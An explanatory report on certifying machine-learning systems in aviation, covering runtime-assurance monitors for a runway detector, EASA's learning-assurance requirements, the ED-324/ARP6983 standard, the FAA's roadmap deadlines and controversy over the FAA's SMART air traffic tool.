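10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers can support the network's share of this with 3,000 failure-free hours. The monitor's share rests mainly on analysis and rigorous development, which are possible because the monitor has requirements that engineers can trace. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. The aircraft must also be able to recover. An airliner on a typical approach descends nearly four metres a second, so if the monitor takes two seconds to react, the aircraft descends almost eight metres before the go-around begins.

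The FAA wants researchers to establish whether the monitor's design is correct and how much confidence the backup deserves. It also asks why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance, but does not answer this question in the roadmap.

Part of the reply is Neogi's advice to use machine learning only when it is necessary. If the backup can do the whole job safely and well, the designer should drop the network. Using both makes sense when the backup is safe but less capable. In a landing system, for example, the network lands the aircraft, and the backup only has to fly a go-around, which keeps the aircraft out of danger but does not get it onto the runway.

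Neogi recommends starting with functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the output and a way to correct errors. Runtime assurance needs all three. It is much less useful when the only description of the task is a large collection of examples, because the monitor has no independent rule to apply. The GE team's system has a further difficulty, since an aircraft already rolling along the runway at speed may have no simple manoeuvre that is certain to be safe.

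### Beyond aviation

Daw and Holloway argue that the three properties are easy to adapt to other industries. They find only four aviation-specific passages in the official description, such as a definition of failure that mentions the aircraft and its occupants. Car standards already require safety goals and tests against them, and one standard, SOTIF, deals with hazards from a vehicle that is working as designed. Daw and Holloway find parallels in the rules for railways and medical devices too. Their comparison shows that the ideas fit these industries, but not that such an argument can establish the safety of a learned system in any of them.

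The method also depends on conditions that cars, trains and medical devices usually meet but general-purpose language models mostly do not. The table compares the runway detector with such a model, and with the same model in a hypothetical pharmacy system that copies prescriptions into a form.

| Condition | Runway detector | General-purpose language model | The model in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
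| A bounded function | Locate the assigned runway | Respond to almost any request | Copy the drug and dose |
| Stated operating conditions | Listed distances, light and weather | Whatever users type | Prescriptions in listed formats |
| A hazard class | Set by the effect on the aircraft | Different for every use | Set by the harm from a wrong dose |
| An accountable designer | The manufacturer | The developer, though others choose many of the uses | The supplier of the pharmacy system |

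The general-purpose model has only the last of these, and only in part. Holloway's framework assumes that the people concerned can express the behaviour they want, but nobody can fully describe what a model should do with every possible request. Neogi adds that a machine-learning component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another, so safety is not an intrinsic property of the component. A developer could not use this method to show that a language model is safe in general.

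The pharmacy supplier has a better chance because it can write down the function, test it on real prescriptions and have a conventional program reject any dose outside the normal range, with a pharmacist as the backup. A wrong dose within the range would still get through, much like the runway detector's 20-metre error.

The supplier would find intent harder to show, because the GE team's argument includes conditions on the training data, which a supplier that buys access to another company's model may never see. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the supplier has to repeat its tests even though it did not choose the change.

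## European rules, the joint standard and the FAA's deadlines, 2019 to 2026

A company that wants to sell the runway detector in both Europe and the United States has to satisfy both EASA and the FAA. EASA writes general requirements first and then applies them to projects, whereas the FAA works on individual projects first and plans to derive general guidance from them. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the two strategies from the manufacturers' point of view. They warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice if the regulators do not agree on a common process.

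### EASA's general requirements

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018, published its first roadmap in February 2020 and issued its first guidance in December 2021. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the plan from machine learning to other kinds of AI, including systems that reason from written rules. One reason was that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards such systems. The concept paper of March 2024 extended the guidance to systems that share work with a person, and the draft third paper of June 2026 covers systems that may operate with no person present.

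EASA sorts AI systems into three levels according to how they divide the work with people. The last column below is an illustration.

| Level | EASA's description | Role of the person | A runway detector at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistance | Decides and acts with the system's help | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 2 | Human-AI teaming (a term the FAA rejects) | Shares tasks with the system and can overrule it | Steers the approach while the pilot handles the radio |
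| 3 | Advanced automation | May be at a remote station or absent | Lands an aircraft with nobody on board |

These levels are separate from design assurance levels, because a Level 1 display that outlines a taxiway could still contribute to a serious accident. EASA will at first accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and none at design assurance level A or B. A learned component must also meet the same standard of rigour even if it is only one part of a larger system.

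The central requirement is "learning assurance". EASA defines it as the planned work that gives enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the result performs as required on new inputs. For the runway detector, the work would include these steps:

1. Define which airports, distances, light and weather the images must cover, then check the images and labels against that definition.
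2. Record how each version of the network came from its data, so that an engineer can trace a fault back to its origin.
3. Test the network on images that the developers did not use for training.
4. Put a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new images than on the test images.
5. Show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it.

The limit in step 4 is called a generalisation bound. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a network gets a fraction ê of n independent test images wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate e satisfies

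e ≤ ê + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 15,000 images, the last term is about 0.01, so a detector that misses the runway in 2% of test images should miss it in no more than 3% of new ones. But this holds only if the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service. Consecutive frames from one landing are almost identical, so 15,000 frames from a few landings provide much weaker evidence.

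EASA also requires explainability for two audiences. Engineers and investigators need to understand how the system reached an output, while a pilot needs information that is useful in the few seconds available. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network, might show engineers that the detector was responding to a row of greenhouses, but it would be of little use to a pilot at 200 feet. Where engineers cannot fully explain a network, EASA expects additional measures to reduce the remaining risk.

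The ethics assessment has a separate origin in seven requirements for trustworthy AI, proposed in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. They include privacy, fairness and accountability as well as technical safety. The group's guidelines are not binding, but EASA built its approach on them. A camera that monitors a pilot's health would therefore raise questions about who can see the recordings, even if it detected every emergency. *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, from the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, places bias and discrimination outside the remit of aviation safety regulators. That position is narrower than the FAA's, because the FAA examines bias that makes a system less safe.

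The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data governance, transparency and human oversight. European aviation rules have to take these into account, so EASA has less freedom than the FAA to leave them out. EASA responded to the Act in November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. It intends to apply its detailed specifications first to the areas of aviation that the Act names, and later to others.

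EASA's schedule has slipped. According to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), the agency expected its Level 3 guidance at the end of 2025 and the related rulemaking at the end of 2027. The Level 3 guidance was still a draft in June 2026, when EASA opened it for comment until 12 August.

### The FAA's three steps

The FAA plans to move from single projects to general guidance in three steps:

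1. **Issue paper.** This covers a single applicant's project.
2. **Certification position paper.** After several similar projects, the FAA writes down the policy that has proved stable for that use of AI.
3. **Advisory circular.** The FAA publishes general guidance that it has harmonised with other regulators.

Collins Aerospace has taken the first step with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a function at level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. It gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper.

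The agreement shows that an applicant can get a neural network through the existing process. It is less useful for the runway detector, which has no conventional algorithm to check it and would need a higher level to steer a landing.

### Advantages and costs

EASA's strategy lets a company read the requirements before it collects any data. This helps in machine learning, because a company that learns too late of a rule on labelling or weather coverage may have to collect its images again. But EASA must write the requirements before it has much experience. For example, it asked for generalisation bounds while MLEAP, a research project it runs with industry, was still investigating practical ways to demonstrate them.

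The FAA's strategy ties requirements to problems that have come up in real projects. Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, who spent 20 years at the FAA certifying new technology, defended this approach at a 2025 industry panel. He contrasted building from concrete examples with trying to "regulate every possibility up front" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

Early applicants bear much of the burden of finding out what evidence the FAA will accept. Collins worked with the agency for more than a year to agree on how to treat a function whose failure would be minor. Another company may have to negotiate its own terms, because an issue paper covers only one applicant, and a start-up is probably less able than Collins to devote a year to this. The FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market.

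The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, still wants early rules to concentrate on lower-risk uses. It warns that regulators who move too quickly could create irreconcilable national systems. The Air Current, a trade publication, welcomed the FAA's roadmap for giving the industry clarity but wrote that the agency had "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA".

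In practice the strategies overlap. EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for one design with a novel feature. The FAA is helping to write the joint industry standard. Before September 2025, the two agencies also pledged to make full use of their bilateral safety agreement, which allows each to accept the other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest going further, with pilot projects that both agencies review from the start.

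### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The main hope for a method common to the FAA and EASA is ED-324/ARP6983, the standard that the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee has been writing since it published its statement of concerns in 2021. The model is DO-178C, which both regulators accept for conventional software, so a company can follow one process for both.

The draft adds a layer called the machine learning constituent between the aircraft system and its software and hardware items. A constituent consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway detector, it would contain the network, the code that shrinks and crops each camera image, and the code that turns the network's output into a position.

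The new layer lets engineers set requirements that they cannot trace to individual weights. They require the constituent as a whole to find the runway to a stated accuracy, and manage its data, training and testing against that requirement. They then build the software and hardware under the existing standards. Treating the parts together also catches errors that separate checks could miss. For example, the training software might average neighbouring pixels when it shrinks an image, while the aircraft's computer drops some of them. The detector could then be wrong even if the network's code were perfect. The draft therefore requires engineers to confirm, after integration, that the installed model performs like the trained one.

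The first issue of the standard covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It applies up to level C, so a company cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

The effect of this limit depends on the aircraft. On an airliner, the standard could cover a runway display whose failure would have limited consequences, but not a detector that steers the landing. On a small single-engine aeroplane, where level C is enough even for catastrophic failures, it could cover a learned system whose failure could cause a fatal crash.

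#### The regulators' reservations

The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. At meetings with industry, the agency has listed six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its intended operating conditions, and outside them.
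- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good an output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

A sensitivity requirement for the runway detector might limit the shift in reported position to one metre when brightness changes by 1%. Engineers can test this on the finished network, however it was produced.

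The committee also describes its approach as performance-based, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis. A well-documented process can still produce a network that misses runways in glare, while tests of the finished network reveal only problems that occur under the test conditions. At level C or below, a company can reasonably supply both process documentation and test results.

EASA is more worried about timing, because it wants the standard ready for its rulemaking under the AI Act. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and ground systems for air traffic management.

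#### A repeatedly delayed publication

The first SAE ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The schedule in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) had a EUROCAE consultation starting in August 2025, a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

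The supporting material is further behind schedule. The committee had planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 30 June 2027. A study of what reinforcement learning would require has the same target date. Companies may have the standard for six months before they can see how the committee would apply it.

### The FAA's deadlines

The roadmap sets dates for some of the FAA's own work but not for the advisory circulars or the joint standard. The table lists the dated tasks. The FAA may have produced the documents that the table marks "No public copy known."

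| Task | Due | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early | Draft, late 2024 | No public copy known |
| Policy memo listing points for the FAA and applicants to discuss | Draft, late 2024 | No public copy known |
| Introductory safety-assurance training for FAA staff and designees | Third quarter of 2025 | Completion unconfirmed |
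| One or more certification position papers | First quarter of 2026 | No public copy known |
| Research comparing training methods | Late 2024 | Completion unconfirmed |
| Research on data analytics for safety | Late 2024 | Completion unconfirmed |
| Research on aberrant behaviour | Late 2025 | No matching report known |
| Research on system-level testing | Late 2025 | Completion unconfirmed |
| Research on machine learning for modelling risk | Late 2025 | Completion unconfirmed |
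| Research on monitoring AI in operation | Late 2025 | A related report, not clearly part of this task |
| Research on numerical methods | Second quarter of 2026 | No matching report known |

The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. This is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the page lists only drafts currently open for comment and the FAA keeps final documents in a separate database. The roadmap promised only drafts of the policy statement and memo, and the FAA could have written those without publishing them.

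The FAA may be gaining the experience it wanted, but a manufacturer planning its first project cannot yet see what the agency learned from Collins or anyone else. Even if the FAA has written a position paper, other applicants cannot use it until it is published.

The FAA has continued to fund research. The GE team's July 2026 study of a level A network fits the roadmap's undated plan for case studies of the Overarching Properties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which appeared in June 2026, is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It examines runtime assurance and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Most of that work predates the roadmap, so the report is hard to count as completing the monitoring task due in late 2025.

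The roadmap's foreword ties the plan to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the plan kept its legal basis because the FAA's power to certify aircraft comes from aviation law.

### Approvals to date

It is not publicly clear whether the FAA has approved any learned system for use on an aircraft. The Collins agreement, the best-documented case, settles how the company will show compliance at level D. It applies to several technical standard orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The agreement does not approve a product, and a company also needs approval to install equipment on an aircraft.

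Universal Avionics may have gone further. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* reports that the FAA authorised Aperture, a video system that uses machine learning for tasks such as detecting obstacles and guiding an aircraft along taxiways. But Aperture also manages video from ordinary cameras and sensors, and the company planned later enhancements. It is unclear whether the authorised version included the learned functions and, if so, at what assurance level.

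Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that warns pilots of small aircraft about other traffic. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that EASA's first formal approvals were due by the end of the year. Neither forecast shows that an approval followed.

### SMART and air traffic management

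In September 2026 the FAA began using a much more visible AI system. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, combines about 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA introduced it at the three main airports around Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025.

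In a letter of 9 October, members of Congress objected that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and said they had heard from several sources that frontline staff received only a few days' notice of the tool, or none (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported their call for a halt. But Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his concerns, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). By late November the dispute had turned to a nationwide rollout, and *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) described new questions from House Democrats about testing, training and oversight.

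The roadmap does not cover SMART because SMART is a tool for using airspace more efficiently. This exclusion is based on the tool's purpose, but a tool meant to reduce delays can still affect safety. If SMART underestimated the traffic heading for a busy area, managers might let too many flights converge there, leaving controllers with more work than they could handle safely.

EASA and the joint committee define their scope differently, since both include ground systems for air traffic management in their work on machine learning. In the United States, the FAA both regulates and operates air traffic management. An aircraft manufacturer must give the FAA its safety evidence before its system enters service. With SMART, the FAA itself holds the evidence, and members of Congress are asking to see it.
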